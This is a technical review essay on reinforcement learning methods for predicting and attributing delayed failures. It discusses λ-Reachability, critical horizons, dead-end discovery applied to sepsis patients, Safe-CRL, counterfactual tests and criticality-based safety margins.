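They describe the λ = 0 run as the one-step method without discounting, and conclude from it that one-step bootstrapping can't reliably carry information about a failure back to early states. But δ is still 0.99 in that run, and with λ = 0 it shrinks distant values just as a discount of 0.99 does in the track example. Comparing λ = 0 with λ = 0.99 therefore doesn't separate the effect of slow learning from that of lower final values.

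Comparing the runs with λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 isolates the effect of slow learning better. On the track, their final values are almost the same, with warning distances of 68 and 69 steps, but the average lookahead is twice as long with λ = 0.5. Recall roughly doubled from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 on all three tasks, rising from 26% to 57%, from 22% to 52% and, with the flying balls, from 24% to 45%. We would expect this if each update carried the warning back twice as far.

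The training schedule also suggests slow learning. The network bootstraps from a slow-moving copy of itself, which the program updated 200 times during the 2,000 training steps, each time moving it a twentieth of the way towards the current network. For values stored in a table, even with perfect fitting between updates, the calculation from the track puts the halfway point about 10 steps before failure. A network may do better because it generalises between similar states, but 2,000 steps were probably too few for the one-step method. Its low recall is good evidence that it learns slowly, but weak evidence of how well it would perform with enough training.

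Early states keep their initial values until information about a distant failure reaches them. Chen and colleagues initialize every state as strongly safe because a wrong positive estimate can sustain itself through the maximum. They also bootstrap from the lower, safer-looking of two networks, whereas Thananjeyan and colleagues use the more pessimistic of two critics. Starting with safe values and using the lower estimate both help learning settle, but an undertrained model will then tend to miss danger rather than overstate it.

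Whole-run training had the best recall and the fewest missed dangers on all three tasks. Chen and colleagues treat it as an ideal for comparison because real data rarely divide into episodes that show the complete outcome. The case for λ-Reachability is that it comes close to whole-run training's performance without needing such episodes.

The delays in these tasks were probably short, because limiting the look-ahead to 50 steps instead of 200 barely changed recall on flat ground (99.98% versus 99.99%). The real robot takes 50 actions a second, so 50 steps is one second.

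When people pushed the real robot on flat ground, λ = 0.5 had the highest recall at 84.26%, followed by 80.91% for λ = 0.99 and 62.07% for the discounted one-step method. Chen and colleagues suggest that long look-aheads rely on predictable futures, which are rare when the input is noisy. Thrown balls follow smooth paths, and a motion-capture system tracked them. In those tests, λ = 0.99 had the highest recall at 73.59%, compared with 48.78% for λ = 0.5 and 13.52% for the one-step method.

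The differences on flat ground are small compared with the spread between runs, which was 11.78 percentage points for λ = 0.5. All the networks used a single random seed. For the hardware tests, the λ method had training terms that the one-step baseline lacked, including one for the sign of the value, so its lead there may not come from the look-ahead alone.

### When the outcome carries little information

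Slow propagation is a fault of the learning rule, and a better rule can fix it. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) describes a limit that no rule learning only from final outcomes can overcome. Its examples are factories that test a product once at the end and language models that are graded only on their final answer.

Suppose a product fails its final test with probability p₀ if an early stage went well and p₁ if it went badly. The *χ²-divergence* measures how easily test results distinguish the two cases:

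χ² = (p₀ − p₁)² / (p₁(1 − p₁)).

The same measure applies to the product's condition at any stage. If sound and faulty products can end up in the same condition at the next stage, some of the difference disappears. Emadi assumes that at most a fraction η < 1 of the divergence survives each stage. If the divergence is Δ² right after the early stage and k stages remain, it is at most η^k · Δ² at the end. To tell the two cases apart with a total error of ε, one needs at least

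(1 − ε)² / (η^k · Δ²)

finished products. For a given number n, this puts a limit on k of roughly ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η), which Emadi calls the *critical horizon*. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 stages for η = 0.9 but only 32 for η = 0.7. In simulated chains built to fit the assumptions, the ability to identify a bad stage fell to chance at or before the predicted distance.

The track doesn't meet the main assumption. Each cell leads to one distinct next cell, so nothing mixes and η = 1, a case that Emadi lists as having no decay. A failure gives as much information about the first cell as about the last, which is why seven whole runs are enough. Missing information is therefore not the reason one-step bootstrapping needs 1,000 failures.

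Where information about an early mistake decays over later stages, the danger from that mistake decays too. If the mistake raises the probability of failure from 1% to 50%, a handful of outcomes is enough to detect it, however many stages separate it from the failure. The bound matters for mistakes that barely change that probability. For example, distinguishing a failure probability of 1% from 1.1% takes at least 8,800 outcomes at a total error of 0.1. Such small increases can still matter if an agent makes thousands of similar decisions, or if a single failure would be catastrophic.

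The bound also applies only to tests that use outcomes alone. Suppose a part is either sound or faulty, and at each of 100 stages it switches condition with probability 0.0257, which gives η = 0.9. A part that starts faulty is then only about half a percentage point more likely to end up faulty than one that starts sound. Detecting this difference from final tests alone would take at least 7,600 parts. But recording the condition of 100 parts at every stage gives 10,000 transitions, enough to estimate the difference at between roughly 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points. Bootstrapping uses transitions in much the same way, which is another of its advantages.

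Emadi applies the theory to value networks for language models, which Kazemnejad and colleagues found to give nearly constant predictions for the early steps of long answers. He argues that this is the best possible prediction under his assumptions, because information is lost as different wordings merge into the same meaning. But one-step bootstrapping gives equally flat early estimates on the track, where no information is lost. Flat estimates alone therefore can't show whether the cause is lost information or slow propagation. Training the same network on whole-run outcomes would help distinguish the two. If its early predictions became informative, that would point to slow propagation.

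Emadi recommends intermediate checks, which shorten the distance that information must travel. For a 50-stage process with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 test items, the critical horizon is about 47 stages, so at least one check is necessary. He also notes that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie reached a more favourable conclusion about final outcomes in 2025, finding that step-by-step labels save at most a polynomial factor in data if the recorded runs cover the relevant states well enough. Emadi replies that in the deep processes he studies, coverage gets exponentially worse with depth.

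### Committing before the damage shows

An agent may also settle on a harmful habit before the consequences appear. Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, simulated the 49-year career of a bricklayer who divides time among seven activities and chooses how hard to work at each. Laying blocks pays best and does the most damage to the knee. Cartilage loss accelerates once cartilage health falls below a certain level. The agents trained without discounting, so distant rewards had full weight.

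The careers of agents that chose both their activities and their effort ended at an average age of 27.8. The simulation ends a career if block-laying takes up less than 15% of the time over five years, and every one of these careers ended for that reason, not because of damage. The rule was hard to learn because the agents couldn't see how they had recently divided their time.

The agents' only warning of damage was a pain-like signal, and removing it made no clear difference. By the paper's formula, the signal rises from 1 with no damage to about 1.09 at a damage level of 0.16, where the careers ended, so it was weak at the levels the agents experienced. Damage doesn't reduce reward until it reaches 0.3, so the agents had little reason to learn what the signal meant.

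Maass and Janzen then fixed the time shares at good values and let the agents learn only how hard to work. All 10 agents worked until 65, but eight of them began at maximum effort and slowed down as the damage grew. They finished with a cartilage score of 0.523, compared with 0.794 for a schedule that the researchers computed backwards from the end of the career. The gap of 0.271 was the same whether training covered 13, 20, 30 or all 49 years.

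The eight agents reached maximum starting effort within the first 1% of training. Maass and Janzen conclude that the early updates follow the immediate reward, and that the agent then gets little experience of working at low effort. Longer runs didn't help, so the problem is different from a slow risk estimate. When Maass and Janzen started the agents at low effort, four of 10 avoided the pattern, up from two. They had decided in advance that six would confirm their explanation and three or fewer would refute it, so the result is inconclusive.

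In a second simulation, of a 20-season basketball career, the gap was 0.150 and only four of 10 agents showed the pattern. Both simulations share the same code. The cartilage score is also an imperfect measure of success. One agent finished with a score of 0.846, higher than the computed schedule's, so either that schedule isn't the best one or a higher score doesn't always mean a higher reward.

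### One bit per failure

In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train agents whose only safety signal is that a run ends when they fail. Their method starts from *contrastive reinforcement learning*, which teaches an agent to reach goals using its own past runs. For each recorded action, the program picks a later state from the same run and treats it as a goal that the action helped to reach. A network learns to score these pairs of action and goal above mismatched pairs, and the policy chooses actions that score highly for its current goal.

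The program picks the later state only from the part of the run before the failure. An action that leads to a fall after 10 steps therefore provides as many successful examples as one followed by 1,000 safe steps. Li and colleagues call the missing quantity the *survival mass*, the probability that a randomly chosen future moment comes before the failure. If L states remain before the failure, it is

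Z = 1 − γ^L.

With γ = 0.99, Z is 0.096 for the action with 10 steps left and almost 1 for the other. The original method in effect divides by Z, which inflates the value of the short run about tenfold. Safe-CRL weights each example by Z and adds the logarithm of a learned estimate of Z to each action's score.

A small separate network learns Z from yes-or-no labels. To make each label, the program draws a random number of steps, averaging 100, and records whether the run failed within that many steps. Because the labels come directly from recorded runs, a failure can change the estimate of Z for a state 100 steps earlier without first changing the estimates for the states in between.

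The discount still limits how much a distant failure counts. The first track cell has Z = 0.63, well below the ledge's 0.99, so it is correctly ranked as riskier. But a state where failure is certain and 460 or more steps away has a higher Z than the ledge and would look safer.

Li and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with the original method on 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks. Average survival time rose in all 12, but in five the agent reached its goal in a smaller share of runs. In one task, a humanoid had to reach a goal and stay there without falling, and its average time at the goal rose from 22.2 steps to 266.4. In a smaller test on the humanoid task, adding log Z alone raised survival from 114 steps to 397, while reweighting the examples alone raised it only to 146.

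These agents avoided failures, whereas Chen and colleagues did not test whether their predictions could help an agent do so. But the original method had no way to count failures against an action, so the gains over it show only that counting them helps. The tasks had no known delay between a mistake and the failure it caused, so the results can't show how long before a failure the learned warning appears.

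Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not account for censoring in their labels. They count a run that reaches its 1,000-step limit as having survived. The average look-ahead is 100 steps, so this mainly affects the last few hundred steps of a run and would matter most for a hazard that agents tend to reach late.

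## Dead-ends: estimating the lowest failure probability still achievable

The most important fact at the junction is that one of the two moves removes every chance of escape. *Dead-end discovery* is a way to learn this from experience by estimating L, the lowest achievable failure probability, without a horizon or a discount. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) developed it for agents that explore. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to recorded data and applied it to hospital patients.

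### Two decision problems

The method requires labels for good and bad endings but not for dead-ends, which Fatemi and colleagues point out may come long before the bad ending. In the 2021 version, the program learns two value functions from the same experience. For the first, the only reward is −1 for reaching a bad ending. For the second, the only reward is +1 for reaching a good ending. Both use γ = 1 and ignore any reward from the task itself.

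In the first problem, a run that ends badly has a total reward of −1, however long it takes, and any other run has a total of 0. The average total is therefore minus the probability of a bad ending, so the policy with the highest average total also has the lowest probability of failure. If Q_D(s, a) is the best achievable average after taking action a in state s, then

−Q_D(s, a) = L(s, a).

Fatemi and colleagues prove this by splitting the probability into three parts: an immediate bad ending, a step into a dead-end, and a bad ending that comes later despite ideal actions. Suppose an action leads straight to a bad ending with probability 0.2, to a dead-end with probability 0.3, and to the patch of ice with probability 0.5. Even a careful agent fails 5% of the time on the ice, so L(s, a) is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525.

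From the first track cell, the agent collects a reward of 0 for 99 steps and then −1. Entering the track therefore has a value of −1, as it would on a track of 10,000 cells. Staying on the main road and stepping onto the ledge both have a value of 0.

Discounting would make the estimate depend again on the number of steps to failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) uses a discount and assumes that a run ends at most H steps after the agent enters a dead-end. With a cost of 1 for failure, a dead-end is then guaranteed only a value of at least γ^(H−1), compared with 0 for a safe state. A designer therefore has to know H to set a threshold that catches every dead-end.

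In the second problem, the best achievable average Q_R(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of a good ending. If this probability is 1 for some action, the state is a *rescue state*. When every run is certain to reach one of the two endings, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D, so the second problem adds no information in theory. In practice, two networks make different errors, and the program can require both to agree before it raises a flag.

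Undiscounted values can stay wrong in a loop, so Fatemi and colleagues require that every state have some probability of reaching an ending. The endless main road doesn't meet this condition, but it would if it led to a destination that counted as a good ending. The road's value of 0 would then come from the destination rather than from the starting estimate. One-step updates would still be slow on a long track.

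### Capping risky actions

The learned values can limit what the agent does. Fatemi and colleagues propose a rule called *security*. If an action leads to a dead-end or an immediate bad ending with probability at least λ, the policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, if a treatment leads to a dead-end 80% of the time, a secure policy gives it at most 20% of the time.

The agent can't apply this rule directly because it doesn't know which states are dead-ends. But L(s, a) is never smaller than the probability in the rule, because it includes the same two cases and adds a third. It is therefore enough to keep

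π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the policy's probability of choosing action a. At the junction, the limit is 0 for entering the track and 1 for staying on the main road. With correct values, the rule therefore forbids the turn 101 steps before the failure.

The original purpose was to make exploration more efficient. In *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a Microsoft patent application, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020) describe an agent that has to cross a bridge. Any step off the bridge starts a fall of random length. The agent explores by choosing each action with probability proportional to 1 + Q_D. All estimates start at 0, so every action is equally likely at first, and actions that lead to falls become rarer as the agent learns. On a bridge of length 25, it learned the task in fewer than 3,000 episodes. They write that conventional exploration may need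 millions of episodes even on shorter bridges.

The rule is less strict about intermediate risks. Suppose one action leads to a dead-end half the time and another is safe. A secure policy may choose the risky action half the time, which gives a 25% chance of entering a dead-end on each visit. Over 10 visits, that chance rises to 94%. This may be acceptable in a simulator, where the agent has to try actions to learn about them, but an agent in use should take the safe action.

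Sometimes no policy can satisfy the limits. If there are two actions and L is 0.6 for both, each action's probability is limited to 0.4, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. In a dead-end every limit is 0, and the agent in the patent application then picks an action at random.

Fatemi and colleagues also prove that in a finite world some threshold separates dead-ends from all other states, and that this threshold doesn't depend on how long the dead-ends last. But the gap between dead-ends and other states may be very small. If an agent has at best one chance in 1,000 of escaping from some state, L is 0.999 there, and a learned estimate is unlikely to distinguish it from a dead-end.

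### A grid with known dead-ends

Life-Gate is a small grid world that Fatemi and colleagues built to illustrate the theory. The agent sees only its coordinates. It can move in four directions or stay still, but in some areas it has a 40% chance at each step of moving right instead. One region consists entirely of dead-ends. Whatever the agent does there, it has a 70% chance at each step of moving right and otherwise stays put, until it reaches a "death gate".

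Although training stopped before the values had fully converged, thresholds of −0.7 for the first value and 0.7 for the second still separated most dead-ends from other cells. Some cells in the top row of the dead-end region didn't meet these thresholds, and the second value was wrong in one corner of the grid. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that a looser threshold of −0.2 could serve as an early warning. For example, if the agent gets pushed right 40% of the time in a cell directly to the left of the dead-end region, L is at least 0.4 there, but the agent may still escape.

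Life-Gate shows that the method can find dead-ends at varying distances from failure, at least when the agent can try every action and the program can store a value for each cell, neither of which is true in a hospital.

### Patients with sepsis

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Fatemi and colleagues studied 19,611 adult intensive-care patients with presumed sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database covering 53,423 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. According to Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, each patient's records run from 24 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it.

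Each step lasts four hours and includes 44 measurements and other patient details. The 25 possible treatments combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One network summarises the patient's history, including the last treatment, as a state. Two others estimate Q_D and Q_R for each treatment. The researchers trained the networks on 75% of the patients, used 5% for validation and tested them on the remaining 2,660 survivors and 282 nonsurvivors.

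A treatment gets a red flag if its Q_D is at most −0.25 and its Q_R is at most 0.75. A state gets a red flag if its median values across the 25 treatments meet the same conditions. Looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85 give a yellow flag. The table shows how often red flags appeared at different times before the last recorded point.

| Hours before the end | States flagged, nonsurvivors | States flagged, survivors | Treatments flagged, nonsurvivors | Treatments flagged, survivors |
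|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

A red state flag 24 hours before the end is usually followed by death, but about nine in ten patients who die have no red flag at that point. Among 1,000 patients with the cohort's death rate, the flags would mark about 10 of the 96 who die and one of the 904 who survive.

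Fatemi and colleagues conclude that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The flags alone don't establish this, because a flag means only that the estimated risk was high after the treatment, which could be because the patient was already very ill. In a true dead-end, for example, no treatment adds any danger. Showing that a treatment did harm requires comparing it with the alternatives.

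This comparison covers 77 survivors and 74 nonsurvivors with long enough records before and after their first flag. Around that time, the treatments patients received had clearly lower estimated values than the best five of the 25. This is better evidence that safer treatments were available, but it relies on the networks' estimates of outcomes under treatments the patients did not receive.

The paper's introduction also says the method captured deterioration 4 to 8 hours ahead of clinical interventions. According to the results section, however, the estimated values turned down 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, just as fluids and vasopressors increased sharply. The doctors had apparently responded to the same change by the time the flag appeared. Their response may even have contributed to the lower values, since the network's description of a patient includes the last treatment.

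### What a red flag measures

A state gets a red flag at an estimated death risk of 25%, far below the 100% that defines a dead-end, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against interpreting red flags as exact mathematical dead-ends. The flag also depends on the median estimate across the 25 treatments, so a state with 13 fatal treatments and 12 safe ones would get a red flag although L is 0. Fatemi and colleagues chose the median because the highest of the 25 estimates is likely to be an extreme error.

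The way training data is sampled also inflates the risk estimates, so they can't be read as plain probabilities. Because deaths are rare in the data, each training batch contains 62 steps drawn from all patients and two drawn only from the final steps of patients who died. If the average record lasted between 36 and 72 hours, this gave each fatal step four to seven times the weight of any other step. A treatment followed immediately by death 5% of the time would then have an estimated risk of 17% to 27%, and the upper end of that range reaches the red threshold.

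The choice of thresholds may make the results look better than they would be on new patients. Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds after examining histograms of the estimated values, and the histograms they show come from the test data. Ideally, the error rates in the table should come from patients whose data was not used to choose the thresholds.

The definition of death is also a problem, because the last recorded point may come hours or days before biological death, for example when staff disconnect life support or a patient asks to stop treatment. If families and doctors usually end treatment for patients in a certain condition, the data will show those patients dying, whether or not continued treatment could have saved some of them. The clinical notes the researchers cite to confirm dead-ends have the same weakness, since they include discussions of moving patients to comfort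 care.

The outcomes are also partly censored, because the study counts a patient as a nonsurvivor only if death came within 48 hours of the final observation. A patient who died three days after that observation counts as a survivor, although the decisive change might have happened during the recorded stay.

### Warnings based on the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace each average value with an estimated distribution of outcomes. They use the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of that distribution. They also add a training penalty that lowers the estimates for treatments missing from the data. They report that warnings come 10 hours sooner on average than with the earlier method, and that detection increases by 20%.

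Some of that improvement could come simply from flagging states at lower failure probabilities. In the first decision problem, the total is −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the CVaR is −p/α if p is below α and −1 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.03, the CVaR is −0.3, which is below a threshold of −0.25. The ordinary average is −0.03, which is above that threshold but below one of −0.025. With exact estimates, CVaR therefore gives the same flags as the original method with a threshold ten times closer to 0.

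Learned estimates contain errors, and training a network on the whole distribution may reduce them. The penalty should also help with treatments that few patients received. Measuring these benefits requires adjusting the thresholds until both methods raise the same number of false alarms, then comparing how early each method warns.

### Imperfect agents and optimistic estimates

L assumes that every later action is ideal. Suppose an agent has to cross 50 ledges in a row and chooses the wrong move on each with probability 0.01. L is 0 at the start, but the eventual failure probability F is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Applying the security rule on every ledge would prevent these failures, because it caps the probability of choosing the wrong move at 0. If the slips come from faulty motors instead of the agent's choices, they are part of the environment and L already includes them.

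The assumption is harder to satisfy in a hospital, where a warning system may flag some bad treatments but nobody knows the ideal treatment at every later step. Fatemi and colleagues therefore describe −Q_D as a minimum probability of death. A patient with an L of 0.1 may face a much higher risk from the care they will actually receive, so doctors would also need an estimate of F.

Estimation errors can also hide dead-ends. In a dead-end, all 25 treatments have the value −1, but the network's estimates will differ. If their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.2 too high on average. Bootstrapping from that estimate passes the error to the previous step, which adds another 0.2. After a few steps, the accumulated error is enough to make a certain death look avoidable, and the error grows with the delay before death.

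Fatemi and colleagues reduce this error with double Q-learning, in which one network picks the best treatment and another estimates its value. This works well only if the two networks make different errors. The researchers acknowledge that deep networks often overestimate values, which leads to fewer false alarms but more missed dead-ends. Giving deaths extra weight in training lowers the estimates, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

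The security guarantee weakens in proportion to the error in the estimates. If the estimate for every dead-end is −0.8 instead of −1, the limit on the probability of entering the track is 0.2 instead of 0, and an agent at that limit would enter on one visit in five.

The paper's result compares learning to avoid dangerous treatments with learning the best ones, for values stored in a table that all start at −1. This is narrower than the claim in Microsoft's article that the method provably needs exponentially less data than standard ones. Starting at −1 makes every untried treatment look fatal, so Fatemi and colleagues warn that it may increase false alarms.

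### Missing alternatives and hidden causes

A state is a dead-end only if every possible action fails, but recorded data cover only the actions that people took. If 10 patients in the same condition received the same treatment and all died, a survival rate of up to 26% is still consistent with the data at the 95% confidence level. Testing all 25 treatments even this roughly would take 250 patients in the same condition. The network fills the gaps by generalising from similar patients and treatments, and Fatemi and colleagues list this extrapolation among the method's limitations.

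More data may not help if something missing from the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose half the patients with identical records are severely ill, and doctors can see which ones. A strong treatment lowers the risk of death in both groups, but doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and only 10% of the mild ones.

| Treatment | Risk if severely ill | Risk if mildly ill | Death rate in the records | Death rate if everyone received it |
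|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.365 | 0.225 |
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

In the records, the strong treatment appears more than twice as deadly as the weak one, even though it is safer for every patient. A risk threshold of 0.25 would flag the strong treatment and pass the weak one. This is a serious concern for the sepsis study because doctors gave more fluids and vasopressors as patients deteriorated. The 44 measurements capture much of a patient's condition, but perhaps not everything the doctors noticed.

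Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, express the difference mathematically. Let w be the hidden condition, P(w) its probability, b(a | w) the probability that the person in the records chose action a, and p(a, w) the resulting chance of failure. For a given visible state,

recorded rate = Σ P(w) · b(a | w) · p(a, w) / Σ P(w) · b(a | w)

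live rate = Σ P(w) · p(a, w),

where each sum runs over all values of w. The recorded rate gives more weight to conditions in which people tended to choose a. The live rate applies to a controller that can't see w. If the recorded choices did not depend on w, the two rates would be equal. An agent that explores for itself therefore avoids the problem, as long as it makes its choices using only the information in its own records.

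Jing and Nakahira use methods from causal reinforcement learning to estimate long-term safety under the live rates. These methods need extra information, such as a recorded variable that partly reveals the hidden one. The controller then limits its actions to keep the probability of staying safe until the end of the episode above a chosen level. Jing and Nakahira demonstrate it in simulations.

They also assume that, given the current visible state, the hidden variable is independent of the past. Gusts of wind that are independent from step to step would fit this assumption, even if the driver felt them and the log left them out, but a hidden illness wouldn't, because a patient who has it now will probably still have it four hours later. Their method therefore couldn't correct the sepsis estimates without further work.

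### Testing without knowing the true dead-ends

Nobody knows which patients were in dead-ends, but researchers can check the estimates against survivors. No one survives a true dead-end, so if a patient reaches a state and survives, that state was not a dead-end. When patients with red flags survive, either the estimates were wrong or the flags cover states from which recovery is possible. A lack of survivors is weaker evidence that a state is a dead-end, since patients may have died because nobody tried the right treatment.

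Dead-ends are also permanent, so a flag that marks a real one should stay on until death. In the test data, 32.6% of nonsurvivors had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. This difference supports treating the flags as signs of serious danger. However, estimated values rose slightly after the first red or yellow flag, and correct estimates could not rise in a true dead-end.

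Actual death rates can also show that the numerical estimates are too high. Doctors can't do better than ideal treatment, so the death rate in any large group of patients should be at least as high as the average L. If the estimated L is 0.4 for 100 similar patients and only 20 die, the estimate is almost certainly too high. If 60 die, the estimate may be correct or far too low, because the extra deaths may or may not have been avoidable.

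Simulators allow a more direct test. An engineer can restore the same state many times and search for a policy that escapes. If a policy escapes reliably, the state is not a dead-end, while a long unsuccessful search makes it more likely that the state is one. Doctors can't run this test, because they can't return a patient to an earlier condition and try another treatment.

For patients, the next best evidence would come from other hospitals, doctors who review the flagged treatments, and eventually trials that give the warnings to only some clinicians. Fatemi and colleagues had gathered none of this evidence at the time, and Microsoft notes that the research did not examine how the warnings would affect care or patient outcomes.

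## Which early decision caused a late failure

After a failure, an engineer with a record of the run wants to know which decision to fix. On the track, that decision is the turn at the junction, 101 steps before the end. But with a horizon of 80, the steps-to-cost model's risk estimate jumps at cell 25, where the agent had no choice. An exact estimate of F would jump at the turn, but engineers rarely have one.

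### Replacing one decision

A more direct approach is to experiment. The engineer restores the state just before a decision, makes a different decision, lets the agent continue, and records how often it fails. Doing the same with the original decision gives a comparison:

effect of the decision = failure rate after the original action − failure rate after the replacement.

The *counterfactual test* measures how much replacing the agent's action would change the outcome. At the junction, entering the track leads to failure (1) and staying on the main road does not (0), so the effect of entering is 1 − 0 = 1. Inside the track, replacing the agent's action changes nothing, so the effect is 0 in all 100 cells, even though each step brings the failure closer.

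The result depends on how the later decisions are made. If they are ideal and the replacement is the safest available action, the effect is the danger that the original action adds, defined earlier in terms of L. Usually the agent's own policy makes the later decisions, and the test then compares values of F. In the rare run that hits the visible obstacle on the open road, driving straight on at the first step instead of changing lane raises the failure rate by only 0.00003, because the agent has 99 more chances to change lane. The same action raises the rate by 0.39 when nine more chances remain, and by 1 at the last step. With ideal later decisions, the effect would be 0 at every step before the last.

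When outcomes are partly random, each branch needs many runs. For failure rates of 50% and 40%, the difference reaches twice its standard error at about 200 runs per branch. Using the same random draws in both branches can reduce that number.

An engineer can find the point of no return in a long run without testing every decision. Dead-ends are permanent, so the engineer can restore the state halfway through the run and search for an escape. If there is one, the point of no return is at that state or later. Otherwise, it is earlier. Each search halves the remaining stretch, so a run of 1,000 steps needs about 10.

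This works only if the search finds an escape whenever one exists. An escape is easy to find at the junction, because the agent's own policy stays on the main road 98% of the time. If the only escape is a long and unusual sequence of actions, the search may miss it, and the estimated point of no return would then be too early.

### Two decisions that are each enough

Suppose a rover sets off on a 100-step journey without oil or coolant, and the lack of either one will destroy its engine near the end. Adding only one doesn't save the engine, so the counterfactual test gives each decision an effect of 0, although adding both would have prevented the failure.

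Assuming ideal later decisions gives a different result. If the rover skips the oil first, failure is already certain by the time it decides whether to skip the coolant, so skipping the oil adds a danger of 1 and skipping the coolant adds 0. This correctly locates the point of no return. But an engineer who fixes only the oil decision will see the engine fail again, because the real agent still skips the coolant.

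Another option is to change decisions in groups. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, averages the effect of a change over every possible order of making the changes. Adding either oil or coolant first has no effect, but adding the other second saves the engine, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

These values show that both decisions matter, but not how many need fixing. If the engine failed only when both fluids were missing, adding either one would prevent the failure, and the Shapley values would still be one half each.

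### Criticality and safety margins

Instead of replacing one decision with a chosen alternative, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, replace several in a row with random ones. They define the *true criticality* of a moment t as the expected loss of discounted reward:

c(t, n) = expected reward under the policy − expected reward if the next n actions are random.

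After the random actions, the agent returns to its policy. The *safety margin* is the largest n for which taking n or fewer random actions keeps the expected loss within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of one point, a margin of 4 means that the agent can take up to four random actions from now and lose no more than one point on average. A margin of 0 means that even one random action would lose more than one point on average.

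Measuring true criticality is too slow for live use because it takes many simulated continuations. Grushin and colleagues therefore use a quick substitute based on how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst. They measured both quantities at one moment in each of 1,000 episodes. For each level of the substitute, they estimated a loss that the true criticality stays below in 95% of cases. A live system can then compute the substitute and look up the margin.

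Suppose failure lowers the score by one point and a random choice at the junction enters the track half the time. The policy enters 2% of the time, so one random action raises the chance of failure by 0.48. Without discounting, this exceeds a tolerance of 0.2, so the margin is 0. On the track, random actions change nothing, so criticality is 0. The safety margin is then unlimited even one step from certain failure, because it measures how much the next decisions affect the outcome, not how safe the agent is.

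The margin also depends on how good the policy is. If the policy always entered the track, a random action at the junction would halve the chance of failure, and criticality would be negative. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low when the agent's own decisions lead to the loss, but argue that the substitute will usually still be high, because the agent formed its strong preference in similar situations where the choice did matter.

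They tested this on Beamrider, a shooting game, with two agents trained with different algorithms. Just before one agent's ship was destroyed, the substitute was in the top 5% of its values in 47% of cases. For the other agent, it was 22%. They suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the first agent's losses, but they didn't test whether a supervisor could still have saved the ship that late. Four steps before destruction, the second agent's margin at a tolerance of 0.5 averaged 0.99, about the same as its average of 0.97 over whole episodes, so it gave no warning at that distance.

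### The horizon error

The simulations behind true criticality have to stop somewhere, so Grushin and colleagues count rewards for only h steps. Write Δr(k) for the reward lost k steps after the random actions begin. The share of the total loss that the cut-off leaves out is

error = [γ^h · Δr(h) + γ^(h+1) · Δr(h+1) + …] / [Δr(0) + γ · Δr(1) + γ² · Δr(2) + …].

The paper assumes that rewards look alike at all times, so the expected loss is m at every step. The numerator of the fraction is then m · γ^h/(1 − γ) and the denominator is m/(1 − γ), so the error is γ^h. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1% requires h = 459, the horizon the paper uses.

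The assumption is reasonable for a game in which the agent scores points steadily, but not for a single late catastrophe. After a wrong turn at the junction, Δr(k) is 0 for the first 100 steps, and the whole loss comes at k = 100. The true error is therefore 100% for a horizon of 100 or less and 0 for a longer one, whereas the formula gives γ^h. With h = 50, the formula gives 61% instead of 100%. A horizon of 459 covers this track but would completely miss the failure at the end of a 500-cell track, while the formula would still give an error of 1%.

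Grushin and colleagues recognise the assumption as a limitation and address it by choosing a horizon so long that discounting makes any reward beyond it small. But a very large loss can still be large after discounting. Failure at the end of the 500-cell track has a weight of 0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the cut-off omits a discounted loss of 6.6 points each time the agent enters the track.

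Discounting can change the margin even when the horizon is long enough. At γ = 0.99, the junction's criticality falls from 0.48 to 0.48 × 0.99^100 ≈ 0.18, which is within the tolerance of 0.2. Random actions after the junction don't affect the outcome, so the margin goes from 0 to unlimited. Grushin and colleagues considered leaving out the discount but thought it unfair to judge an agent by total reward when it had learned to maximise discounted reward. Their objection is reasonable when judging the agent's competence, but a supervisor who wants to prevent the failure needs the undiscounted figure.

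### Actions the agent cannot undo

The tests so far need failures, or simulations long enough to reach them. An agent on the track could discover much sooner that it can't turn back. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines an action's *degree of reversibility* as the highest probability, under any policy, of ever returning to the state where the agent took it. Entering the track has a degree of reversibility of 0.

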